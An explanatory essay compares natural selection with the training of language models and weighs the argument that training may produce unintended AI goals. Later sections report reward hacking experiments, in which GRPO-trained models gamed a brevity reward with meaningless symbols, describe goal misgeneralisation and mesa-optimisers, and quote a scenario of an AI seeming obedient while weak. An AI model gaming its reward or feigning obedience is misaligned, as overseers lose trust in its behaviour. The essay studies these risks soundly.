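# Natural selection as a model for AI goals, and what selection explains about altruism and restraint

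## What does natural selection do, and why is it compared with training an AI?

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when heritable variants differ in how many copies they leave. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea in 1858, and biologists have used it ever since to explain how eyes, wings and instincts could arise without a designer. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) compare it with the training of AI systems. Selection favoured reproduction, yet it produced human beings who want friendship, music and ice cream. AI companies now make their systems by a process that also favours good results without anyone designing the inner workings, so these writers argue that the systems may also end up with goals that nobody intended. Whether that follows depends on what selection does, how developers train a model, and which parts of the two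 processes correspond.

### Variation, heredity and reproduction

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes in their 1978 wording. Individuals of a species differ in body and behaviour, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Darwin gave the example of a population of wolves in which some have longer legs. Those wolves run faster, catch more prey, starve less often, and leave more pups, which also have long legs.

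Suppose that 10 wolves in 1,000 have long legs, that each pup has a single parent and takes after it exactly, and that a long-legged wolf leaves on average 1.1 pups for every 1.0 that a short-legged wolf leaves. If p is the share of long-legged wolves now, their share in the next generation is

p′ = 1.1p / (1.1p + 1.0(1 − p))

The share rises from 1% to 1.1% in one generation, a change too small for anyone watching the wolves to notice. After 10 generations it is about 2.6%. It passes 50% in the 49th generation and 99% in the 97th. Only the make-up of the population changed. No wolf's legs grew longer because it needed them to, and no wolf did anything to improve the species.

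If any one of the three ingredients is missing, the process stops. If long legs came from a good diet in puppyhood, long-legged wolves would still have more pups, but those pups would have ordinary legs. Philosophers have also found cases that fit the principles poorly. Real wolves carry two copies of each gene, and if the animals with one copy of each variant do best, selection can hold both variants at a steady level, so the population stops changing. Conversely, a variant that leaves the same average number of offspring as its rival, but twice as early, will spread. The principles don't depend on DNA, and theorists have tried applying them to immune cells and to ideas that pass from person to person.

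A variant's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to leave, usually relative to its competitors. In the example, the two values are 1.1 and 1.0. Because fitness is an expected number, a long-legged wolf killed by lightning had the same fitness as its long-legged sister that survived. Health and strength matter only to the extent that they affect that number.

Genes can spread through other relatives as well as offspring, because relatives carry copies of them too. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton defined inclusive fitness to account for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes it as an organism's own fitness plus its effects on the fitness of others, each weighted by relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance the other animal is to carry the same gene, and is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for full cousins. If an animal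 gives up one expected offspring so that its full sister can raise three more, its own fitness falls by 1 but its inclusive fitness rises by ½ (3 × ½ − 1).

Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night. Vervet monkeys call out when they see a predator, which draws its attention to them. The extreme case is the sterile worker in an ant or bee colony, which has no offspring and spends its life helping to raise the queen's. Presumably the ant has no conscious intentions. A mother who looks after her child out of pure love raises her own fitness, so her care is not altruism by this definition. So we can't infer an animal's motives from how its behaviour affects reproduction, or the reverse.

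### "Selected for" and "wants"

The same gap exists for traits that have nothing to do with helping. Saying that a trait was selected for some effect means that individuals with the trait left more copies of it in the past because of that effect, whereas saying that an animal wants something describes the machinery inside it today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the taste for sugar as an example in Read the Sequences' *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Over thousands of generations, people who liked sugar ate more of the scarce foods that kept them alive, and had more children. They passed on a sensor on the tongue, wired to circuits that make a person want more of what he has just eaten. The sensor exists because it helped people get calories and have children, but the eater doesn't have to want either.

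The distinction made little difference while food was scarce. It matters more now that chocolate is cheap, because the same taste leads people to eat in ways that can damage their health and even their chances of having children. Yudkowsky's title states the general point that organisms carry out the adaptations they inherited and do not work out what would maximise their fitness. He credits the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote about it in 1992. Another essay on Read the Sequences describes an imaginary animal that wants only to reproduce. It would eat because it had concluded that reproduction requires food, and it would leave sweets alone once they made it less likely to have offspring.

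An inherited want can leave behaviour flexible. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander writes that evolution gave him hunger, and that he learned for himself to satisfy it by opening his fridge and eating a slice of cheese. In a simpler animal, the behaviour itself may be inherited. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, give the example of squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, and their descendants have an urge to hide nuts. They don't need to understand that winter is coming, and they have no views about their genes.

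### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that set how strongly each unit in a large network influences the next. These numbers start out random, so the output is random at first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the often overlapping stages in which developers turn such a network into a usable product.

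Developers begin with pre-training. They collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and have the model predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) from the words before it. An error score measures how far off each prediction was. This score is commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was 10%, the score is about 2.30. At 11% it is about 2.21, and at 100% it is zero.

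Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the score down. For every parameter, the computer calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. Then it shifts all of them at once, each by a small amount in the direction that helps. In symbols,

new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that parameter)

The computer repeats this many times, using new text each time. For a leading model, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During this process, the network forms internal features that nobody wrote by hand. These features form because they help with prediction.

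The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a useful assistant. Given a question, it may write more questions instead of answering. So developers train it further, usually first on examples of the kind of answer they want, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this kind of later training, together with extra computing power at the time of use, has accounted for a growing part of recent progress.

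"Reward" in this setting means a number that changes the parameters. It doesn't imply pleasure, just as biological altruism doesn't imply kindness. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made the same reservation about a machine he proposed to teach with reward and punishment signals. He also expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". That fairly describes the people who train language models. They choose the text, the network's layout and the scoring procedure, and the training algorithm sets the billions of parameters. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares them to someone who gives a plant water, soil and sunlight without having to know about DNA or photosynthesis.

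### What counts as a goal

Asking whether a trained model has the goal its developers intended requires a definition of "goal" that applies to both animals and software and does not assume an inner life. Here, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour keeps steering towards across different situations. *The Road to Wanting*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, builds up to a similar definition from simple cases. A rock rolling downhill does not have the goal of reaching the bottom, since any hollow will stop it. An object that changed course around every hollow until it reached the bottom would come closer to having that goal. A thermostat shows this kind of steering to a small degree, because it keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit in both cold and hot weather. But if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater indefinitely.

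Goals in this sense come in degrees. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that dragged a cricket to the mouth of her burrow, went in to inspect it, and came out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, forty times in all. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket in without inspecting the burrow again after two or three repetitions. Both wasps had behaved as if they were aiming to get a cricket into the burrow, and the difference in how they pursued that goal showed only under an unusual disturbance.

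A disturbance can also show which outcome the behaviour is directed at. In studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, beavers plug holes in response to the sound of running water and ignore visible leaks that people have made silent. This suggests a narrower aim than the one they speculate about in *The Road to Wanting*, where a beaver may treat a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever means work. On an ordinary river, stopping leaks and stopping the noise produce the same dam, so years of watching beavers there would not show which of the two they aim for. Developers face the same difficulty when they have seen a model only in situations where the intended goal and some other goal call for the same behaviour.

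The definition also separates a system's goal from its maker's. For example, the engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue wanted scientific fame, among other things, while Deep Blue steered the position on a chessboard.

### Three comparisons

People who compare AI with evolution do not all have the same comparison in mind, and much of the disagreement begins there.

The most familiar comparison likens evolution to a training run. Steven Byrnes describes it in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay he wrote to oppose it. When a program learns to play Pac-Man, an inner algorithm reads the screen and chooses moves, while an outer algorithm keeps editing the inner one so that it plays better. On this view, the human brain is also an inner algorithm, and natural selection is the outer one that shaped it. Genes correspond to parameters, and fitness to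 the training score. If the comparison held, a model could do well on everything its developers scored and still end up with goals that had merely correlated with a high score, as sweetness once correlated with nourishment.

Another comparison matches evolution to the AI's designers and learning within a lifetime to the training run. Turing made a version of it in 1950, when he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and natural selection to the "judgment of the experimenter". Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes many systems as a slow outer process, such as reproductive success or bankruptcy, training a faster learner inside it. If this comparison held, the best evidence about what a model will come to want would be how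 people acquire their wants from rewards and experience, and we would learn much less from the gap between human desires and genetic success.

The two are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the people who develop modern AI play the role of natural selection, which sounds like Turing's arrangement. But they go on to describe a process within a training run, in which training strengthens whatever internal structures produce the behaviour people want.

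The remaining comparison concerns many AI systems and is closer to a literal claim than an analogy. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems are becoming a population under selection. They vary, new systems inherit features from earlier ones, and companies keep and copy some designs while dropping others. If he is right, the traits that get systems kept and copied will become common. This could happen even if every training run produced exactly the goal its developers intended, because developers intend different things and their systems would still compete for use.

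## How alike are natural selection and gradient descent as processes?

Natural selection and gradient descent both work in small steps. Each step goes in whatever direction gives slightly better results now, even if that leads away from something much better further on. The equations for a single step also have almost the same form. But those equations leave out a lot, including where the variation comes from, how much information a step can carry, and who chose the score.

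### The two update rules

For traits that vary by degree, such as height, biologists predict the effect of selection with the Lande equation. For a single trait it reads

change in the average trait = heritable variance × slope of fitness with respect to the trait

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and only the part that offspring inherit counts here. The slope is the amount by which relative fitness rises for each extra unit of the trait. Written the same way, the rule for gradient descent given earlier is

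change in a parameter = −step size × slope of the error with respect to that parameter

The gradient descent rule has a minus sign because developers want the error to fall, while selection pushes fitness up. Otherwise the two rules have the same form, except that selection has variance where gradient descent has the step size.

The wolves from the previous section are a numerical example of this. If every long-legged wolf has a trait value of 1 and every short-legged wolf has a value of 0, the average value is the share of long-legged wolves, p, and the variance is p(1 − p).

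| Share with long legs | Variance | Slope of relative fitness | Rise in one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.100 | 0.10 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.095 | 2.38 percentage points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.091 | 0.09 percentage points |

Long legs give about the same fitness advantage throughout, but the population changes roughly 24 times as fast in the middle as at the start because the variance is 25 times as large. A developer could produce the same pattern by raising the step size 25-fold halfway through training and then lowering it again.

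Developers choose the step size, but nobody sets the variance of a wild population. Frank (2025) points out in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that selection uses up that variance. The better variants spread and the others disappear, so the population loses its ability to move further in the same direction until mutation or some other process restores the variety.

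With several traits, the variance becomes a matrix that also shows which traits tend to go together. Suppose leg length in wolves has a heritable variance of 4 cm², ear length has a heritable variance of 1 cm², and the covariance between them is 1 cm², so long-legged wolves tend to have long ears. Each extra centimetre of leg adds 0.02 to relative fitness, and each extra centimetre of ear subtracts 0.01. In one generation, the average leg grows by 4 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.07 cm. The average ear grows by 1 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 cm, even though longer ears reduce fitness.

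Plain gradient descent never does this to a parameter, since it moves each one according to its own slope. But it can do it to behaviour. If changing one parameter shortens a model's answers and also, half as strongly, makes the model leave out warnings, then training that rewards only brevity will remove warnings too. The Lande equation is therefore closer to how a network's behaviour changes than to how its parameters change, because a matrix also determines how much training one behaviour changes the others.

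Frank, an evolutionary biologist, derives both rules from one formula:

change = **M** **f** + **b** + noise

Here **f** is the force, usually the slope of performance. **M** is the metric, a matrix that stretches or shrinks movement in each direction. The bias **b** covers changes with other causes, such as momentum from earlier steps. The equation becomes the Lande equation when **M** is the population's covariance matrix, and gradient descent when **M** sets the same step size for every parameter. Adam, an often-used refinement of gradient descent, adds momentum and adjusts the step size for each parameter.

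He starts from the Price equation, an accounting identity for the change in a trait's average across a population. Part of that change comes from some variants becoming more common. This part equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is the trait's variance times the slope of a line fitted to fitness against the trait. As the variants cluster more tightly around a single point, that slope approaches the ordinary gradient there, so the equation can also describe a single network.

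Frank calls the formula a universal mathematical structure and "not an empirical hypothesis". It also covers both Newton's method for finding the top of a curve and the use of Bayes's rule to update beliefs, but neither is used to draw conclusions about human desires. The derivation explains why the equations look alike, but we can't use a formula that fits almost any process of improvement to predict what evolution or training will produce.

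### When random mutation follows the gradient

Natural selection can follow a slope without computing it, as a very simple model shows. An organism splits into a perfect copy and a mutant, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive and split again. The genome is represented by a position on a map, where fitness rises towards the east. Each mutation moves it one metre north, south, east or west with equal probability. A mutant displaced to the east replaces the copy 51% of the time, one displaced to the west 49%, and one displaced north or south 50%. Northward and southward moves cancel out and eastward moves slightly outnumber westward ones, so on average the lineage moves straight up the slope. It does so very inefficiently. After 100 successful mutations it has moved an average of one metre east, while random wandering has typically carried it about ten metres from where it began.

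The average step of this process points exactly along the fitness gradient if three conditions hold. Fitness must depend only on the genome, not on time or on what other organisms do. Mutations must be equally likely in every direction. They must also be vanishingly small, so that the slope does not change over a step. The simple version also assumes that there is no sexual reproduction and that only one mutation competes at a time. A similar result can hold for larger populations that mix their genes, provided that every mutation eventually either spreads to everyone or dies out, and that mutations do not alter one another's effects.

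None of the three conditions holds in nature. Climates change, and predators and prey evolve. Fitness also depends on the rest of the population. When daughters are common, parents who have sons leave more grandchildren, but this advantage shrinks as sons become common, so both sexes persist. Genomes are strings of four chemical letters, so mutations can't be arbitrarily small, and even the smallest may disable a protein. Mutations are also more likely in some directions than in others. This bias affects the path a population takes, but it need not stop fitness from rising. Changing fitness is a more serious departure, because the population then has no fixed hill to climb. Evolution may therefore be closer to training programs against one another, as developers have done with game-playing systems, than to training one program on a fixed score.

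Even where the conditions hold, the two processes differ in their randomness. Developers estimate the gradient from one batch of examples at a time. If two parameters always respond together to the same examples, a misleading batch pushes both the wrong way at once, whereas in the mutation model their errors are independent. The result is also less surprising than it first looks, because the average step can only follow the fitness slope when everything else in the model is symmetrical.

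*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) gives a version of this result for neural networks, adapting work from the 1990s on simulated particles. The procedure adds a small random number, with variance σ², to every parameter of one network. It keeps the change if the error falls. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is. With β = 10, for example, a change that raises the error by 0.1 is kept 37% of the time. As the mutations become very small, this procedure turns into gradient descent plus random noise, with a step size of βσ²/2, so the speed again depends on a variance, here that of new mutations.

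Whitelam and colleagues' result does not require a population, and their simulations showed the match between evolution and gradient descent in both shallow and deep networks with mutations of ordinary size. They did not extend the result to more complex schemes in which networks exchange information or change their layout. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman cites the shared limit as support for comparing training with evolution, and describes the standard way of calculating gradients as a vastly more efficient way to compute the same update.

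### Evolutionary search on language models

Since 2025, researchers have been able to compare evolution with gradient descent on language models with billions of parameters by training the same model both ways. In each round of the evolutionary method, called evolution strategies, the computer makes a few dozen copies of the model and adds a small random number to every parameter in each copy. All the copies answer the same questions and receive scores. The computer then averages the random changes, counting those from high-scoring copies positively and those from low-scoring copies negatively, and adds a fraction of the result to the original model. It discards the copies and begins the next round. This method doesn't require a gradient, but it isn't quite natural selection, because no copy survives to have descendants.

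Earlier experiments used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used 30 copies for models a thousand times that size. One of their tests was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 10.0% of the puzzles before training and 60.5% after evolutionary training. The best of five reinforcement learning variants brought it to 43.8%. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, larger language models need even fewer copies. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a way to generate the random changes with less computation, and reports slightly lower error at predicting text than standard gradient training, 3.40 against 3.58 bits per byte.

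Qiu and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. They rewarded a model for short answers, whether or not the answers were correct. Their gradient-based method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered in a few meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for drifting from the original model. The evolutionary method never did, although it had no such penalty and reached similar scores.

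The researchers suggest that a hack has to be robust to survive evolutionary search, because the method raises the average score of many slightly different models, and a trick that works for one exact setting of the parameters may fail for nearby settings. GRPO, by contrast, adds randomness at each word, which gives it many chances to find a single symbol that earns a reward. This explanation is plausible, but they say they still lack direct evidence for their wider account of how the two methods differ. The experiment used one model and one crude reward, with four runs per setting. A somewhat stronger penalty also stopped GRPO from hacking and gave it an average score of 0.911, close to the evolutionary method's best of 0.919.

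A search that doesn't use gradients can also exploit a flaw in the scoring procedure, if something proposes candidates that exploit it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes a search that rewrites a model's instructions and keeps what scores well, without changing the model's parameters. The language models that proposed new instructions seemed to avoid suggesting reward hacks, probably because of their own safety training. When the researchers explicitly asked for hacks, the search reached significantly higher rewards in at least one test environment.

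The two methods also change a model's parameters differently. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in sequence. On Countdown, the first task, both methods raised accuracy from 20.5% to about 75%, but the evolutionary method moved the parameters 87 times as far as GRPO did, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's. The evolutionary method changed nearly all of the parameters, while GRPO left about 88% of them practically unchanged.

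Most of that distance was random wandering, as on the map earlier. If a direction has no effect on the score, nothing pulls the parameters back along it, and the random changes add up. The expected squared distance is

(step size)² × number of rounds × number of parameters ÷ number of copies

With their settings, the squared distance should be 0.00075² × 100 × 4 billion ÷ 30 = 7,500, which makes the distance about 87. They measured 87.28. Hoy and colleagues mention that researchers have seen similar random walks in the evolution of an influenza virus.

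The wandering also affected abilities that nobody was training. After all four tasks, the model trained with the evolutionary method had lost 3.7 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and gained 2.2 on a test of following instructions. The model trained with GRPO had gained 0.8 points on general knowledge and lost 1.3 on following instructions. On average, the evolutionary method also changed the model's answers on tasks it wasn't being trained on more than GRPO did, though this varied widely between runs. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) had already reported that, in smaller models, the method erased more earlier abilities than GRPO did. Developers of the method announced a fix in Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026).

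These experiments weaken any argument that two processes will have similar results because their equations are similar. Both methods trained the same model on the same tasks to similar scores, but they changed its other behaviour differently. Unintended goals, if a model has them, would show mainly in behaviour that the training score did not cover. Evolution and the training of a language model have far less in common than these two methods do.

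### Selection and the supply of variation

The two processes may have a deeper similarity in where useful variation comes from. Many mutations have almost no effect, so a population can spread out over a huge number of different genomes that work about equally well. This variety can matter when conditions change, because some members may already be close to what the new conditions require. Networks have similar freedom: Hoy and colleagues estimated that about 96% of the directions in which they could change their main model behaved as if they had no effect on the score. When they blended the two trained versions in various proportions, accuracy held up across the whole range.

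Selection might also favour genomes that tend to produce useful mutations, an idea called selection for selectability. For example, an environment might switch every 1,000 generations between favouring tall, dark animals and favouring short, pale ones. In one lineage, a single common mutation changes both traits, and the lineage adapts within 50 generations of a switch. Another lineage needs several separate mutations and takes 250. If being poorly adapted reduces fitness by 5%, the first lineage has an average advantage of 5% × 200/1,000, or 1%. Over many switches it should outcompete the other, and its descendants will inherit a genome whose random mutations tend to produce the combinations of traits that the environment alternately favours.

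Training a network similarly changes which behaviours the next training step can easily alter, and which others will change with them. Researchers call this feature learning. It might help explain why training on one narrow task sometimes changes how a model behaves elsewhere, but this is still speculation.

Selection for selectability may not matter much in nature. Selection cannot favour a variant today for a benefit that arrives 900 generations later. If the variant reduces fitness now, it may die out before the next switch. Sexual reproduction also tends to separate a gene that makes good mutations more likely from the mutations themselves. Most variants of this kind probably spread because they were useful, or at least harmless, from the start. The objection is weaker for organisms that pass on their genomes whole, which are also the most similar to a network in training. If both processes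 do organise their own variation in this way, it is probably because any very large search tends to. We would then learn something about how trained networks change, but little about which goals they end up with.

### The genome, the data and the designers

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the comparison with evolution, but *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, describes where they think it fails. The difference they consider most important is how much information each process can store. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Everything that selection has contributed to the human brain had to fit into that. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each,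 more than a thousand times as much. The gap may be smaller than it looks. One reader of Buckman's essay suggests that developers use so many parameters because it makes training practical, and that the essential network inside is much smaller.

The two processes also store information at different rates. If one in four offspring survives to breed, then by the simplest count selection has picked one option out of four, which is two bits of information per generation. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each of billions of parameters from every batch of text. These slopes overlap a great deal, so they don't provide billions of independent facts, but Yudkowsky and Soares are surely right that a network can learn more from a thousand batches than a genome can gain in a thousand generations.

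What this implies for an AI's goals is less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes kind AI systems less likely. They argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a genome has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. A simpler solution was to build people who, at least sometimes, really cared about their friends and about honesty. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate conversational habits, so it can produce friendly talk without producing real care. They therefore think training would be unlikely to recreate human kindness, even in an imitation of the environment in which humans evolved.

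The same extra room could help developers. Selection could not write "have as many descendants as possible" into a brain, and instead produced crude substitutes such as a taste for sugar. Training can adjust every part of a network in response to detailed examples, so it might instil a complicated goal that no genome could hold. But a network with room for the intended goal also has room for thousands of habits that produce the same answers in training, so the outcome also depends on which of them the training examples rule out and which are easiest for gradient descent to find. The account of friendship is a hypothesis, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how such feelings evolved.

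Natural selection can change how an organism is built, while gradient descent only sets the parameters of a network whose architecture developers have fixed. Partly for this reason, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) suggests that gradient descent corresponds better to the learning rules that evolution gave the brain than to evolution itself.

The targets also differ. Nobody chose what would count as fitness, and it kept changing as climates, rivals and parasites changed. Developers choose a score and can keep it fixed for as long as they like. This helps if the score is good, because training keeps pushing towards the same result, but it also means that training steadily reinforces whatever behaviour a flawed score rewards, as happened with the reward for short answers. Even with a fixed score, a deployed model may meet situations that its training never included,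 just as people with an evolved taste for sugar later met cheap chocolate.

The two processes also differ in what they learn from. A language model is trained on an immense record of people explaining, helping, arguing and apologising, whereas natural selection had no examples of the animal it would produce. It seems reasonable to expect this record to bring models closer to human ways of acting than the comparison with evolution would suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting a behaviour is not the same as sharing its causes, so a model can learn what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as it can learn what drunk people say without getting drunk. Friendly text is therefore weak evidence of what goes on inside a model, but the inside need not be alien, since one way to predict friendly people is to have something in the network that works like friendliness.

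Finally, developers can look at what they have made and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares write that evolution would almost certainly not produce the same results if it were rerun from about the stage of the jellyfish. Nobody was there to compare runs of evolution or reject a bad one. When GRPO produced models that answered in meaningless symbols, Qiu and colleagues strengthened the penalty and ran the training again without the problem. That failure was easy to see, but a model with the wrong goal that still gave the right answer in every test would give its developers no reason to run the training again.

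## Does human evolution show that training produces unintended goals?

The argument from human evolution has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness and nothing else.
2. The people it produced do not want inclusive fitness as such.
3. Training an AI system is like natural selection in the respect that matters here.
4. Therefore, trained AI systems will want something other than what their developers trained them for.

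Writers draw either a weaker or a stronger conclusion from human evolution. The weaker one is that an AI system may come to want something other than what its developers intended, so they can't assume that good results in training come from the intended goal. The stronger one is that the system almost certainly will, and that its goals will be very far from the intended ones. Human evolution could support the weaker conclusion without supporting the stronger one.

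### From chocolate to sucralose

Yudkowsky used the taste for sugar as his example in 2007. *Thou Art Godshatter*, another of his essays from that year, adds the example of contraception. Sexual pleasure doesn't depend on whether conception is possible, so people could invent condoms and still enjoy sex.

The essay also explains why selection did not produce animals that want to reproduce and work out how. Long before any animal could reason about distant consequences, brains learned from rewards. A young ape can find fatty food delicious without being able to foresee that the fat will help it live through the winter. When human ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get the things that already felt rewarding, which required a fairly small change to the brain. Aiming at fitness would have required rebuilding the brain's whole system of motivation, a concept that nobody had before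 the 20th century, and detailed knowledge of what leads to reproduction. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". He allows that another billion years of selection might make an intelligent species care only about reproducing.

Contraception was already a familiar puzzle in evolutionary psychology. Econlib (2010) quotes the usual answer from Robert Wright's *The Moral Animal*, which is that people evolved to love sex and then to love the children who result, but not necessarily to look forward to having them, and that this was enough to keep people reproducing until modern contraception.

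*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced vocabulary for applying the comparison to AI. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the resulting network also searches through plans, there are two optimisers, each with its own objective. The paper calls the training procedure the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". In the paper's account of evolution, human brains search for ways to get what people want, whereas plants only follow rules of thumb that selection has favoured.

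They give the example of a program that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the two goals require different behaviour, and it is impossible to tell from the training scores which one the program will pursue. If it skilfully makes its way to the red objects, it is pursuing a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Researchers now usually call this goal misgeneralisation.

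In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) gave the comparison with evolution a larger role. Apes couldn't have eaten or had sex for the sake of their genes, because they couldn't reason about fitness. Soares stresses that people can reason about it and still don't eat or have sex for that purpose. Clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, he writes, but not to replace their enjoyment of a good meal with calculations about reproduction. He expects the same pattern in AI systems, whose abilities will carry over to new situations in a "sharp left turn" while the goals that developers tried to instil will not.

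In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares add the example of sucralose, a sweetener that gives people a sweet taste with almost none of the calories that made the taste useful. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the book at length in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. In one passage he quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI which seems obedient while it is weak might later invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". It would then satisfy whatever drive its training had left it with, and its developers would get nothing they wanted. In another, they call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. The comparison with evolution is thus part of their case that misaligned goals are nearly certain, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had used it to illustrate that such goals are possible.

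### Did selection have a target?

Premise 1 treats fitness as the target of selection. On another view, fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, each with two copies of a colour gene. Thirty-six have two pale copies, 48 have one pale and one dark, and 16 have two dark. The breeder keeps all 36 of the palest moths, 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest, and each of these passes on 100 copies of the gene. The pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, or 45 per original copy, while the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, or 32.5 per original copy. The pale variant therefore has the higher fitness, and its share rises from 60% to 67.5%. But it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, because the breeder was selecting for pale moths and the fitness figures only measure how strongly.

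In the wild, what selection favours keeps changing and can even reverse. Dark peppered moths became common in sooty English cities, where birds found them harder to spot, and pale ones took over again when the air cleared. Some bacteria make both a poison and its antidote. While they are rare, the poison kills their competitors. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so bacteria that stop making it do better. When the poison has gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, and once bacteria stop making that, a new poisoner can restart the cycle.

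Selection also favoured caring for one's children, and most parents still work hard to keep their children alive. Developers who train a model to recognise pictures don't keep changing what counts as a correct answer, so this training seems more like selection for parental care than selection for fitness in general. If so, human evolution may even be evidence that trained goals tend to last.

This objection weakens the analogy but doesn't defeat it. Nobody chose a colour for the wild moths. Dark or pale colouring spread wherever it helped them survive and reproduce, so it is more accurate to say that selection favoured reproduction than that it favoured a particular colour. Similarly, when a program learns Go by playing against itself, a trick may win games until the program's opponents learn to answer it and lose them afterwards, but training rewards winning throughout.

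The argument can also be made without assuming that selection has a target. Hunger, lust and curiosity spread because of their effects in ancestral surroundings. People still have these drives, but they now affect reproduction differently. Similarly, an AI system's drives could stay exactly the same while its behaviour stopped producing the results its developers had trained it for. The objection is more of a problem for the stronger conclusion that a process with one fixed standard will miss it. If selection favoured many traits at many different times, the variety of human wants may simply reflect that history, which would make it poor evidence for that conclusion.

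### What people want

Taken literally, premise 2 is hard to deny. Anyone who wanted inclusive fitness above all else would immediately accept an offer to be replaced by a being that has all their genes and will spend every waking hour spreading them. Almost everyone would refuse, without first working out whether the replacement would leave more descendants.

But what people want may be fairly close to what selection favoured. According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, most people want there to be many future people who resemble them in body and mind, which amounts to wanting their genes to spread. The essay distinguishes molecular genes, which are stretches of DNA, from Mendelian genes, which are units of heredity. An animal could easily pack extra copies of its DNA into every cell, but selection would not favour this because the animal would have no more offspring. So people who care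 about passing on their traits but not about DNA molecules are not missing what selection favoured.

This answer works well for one common illustration, in which parents would still love a child whose mind had moved from a body into a computer. If such children had children who took after them, something like heredity would continue. The answer doesn't explain why people would refuse the replacement, which would pass on the same genes to more descendants.

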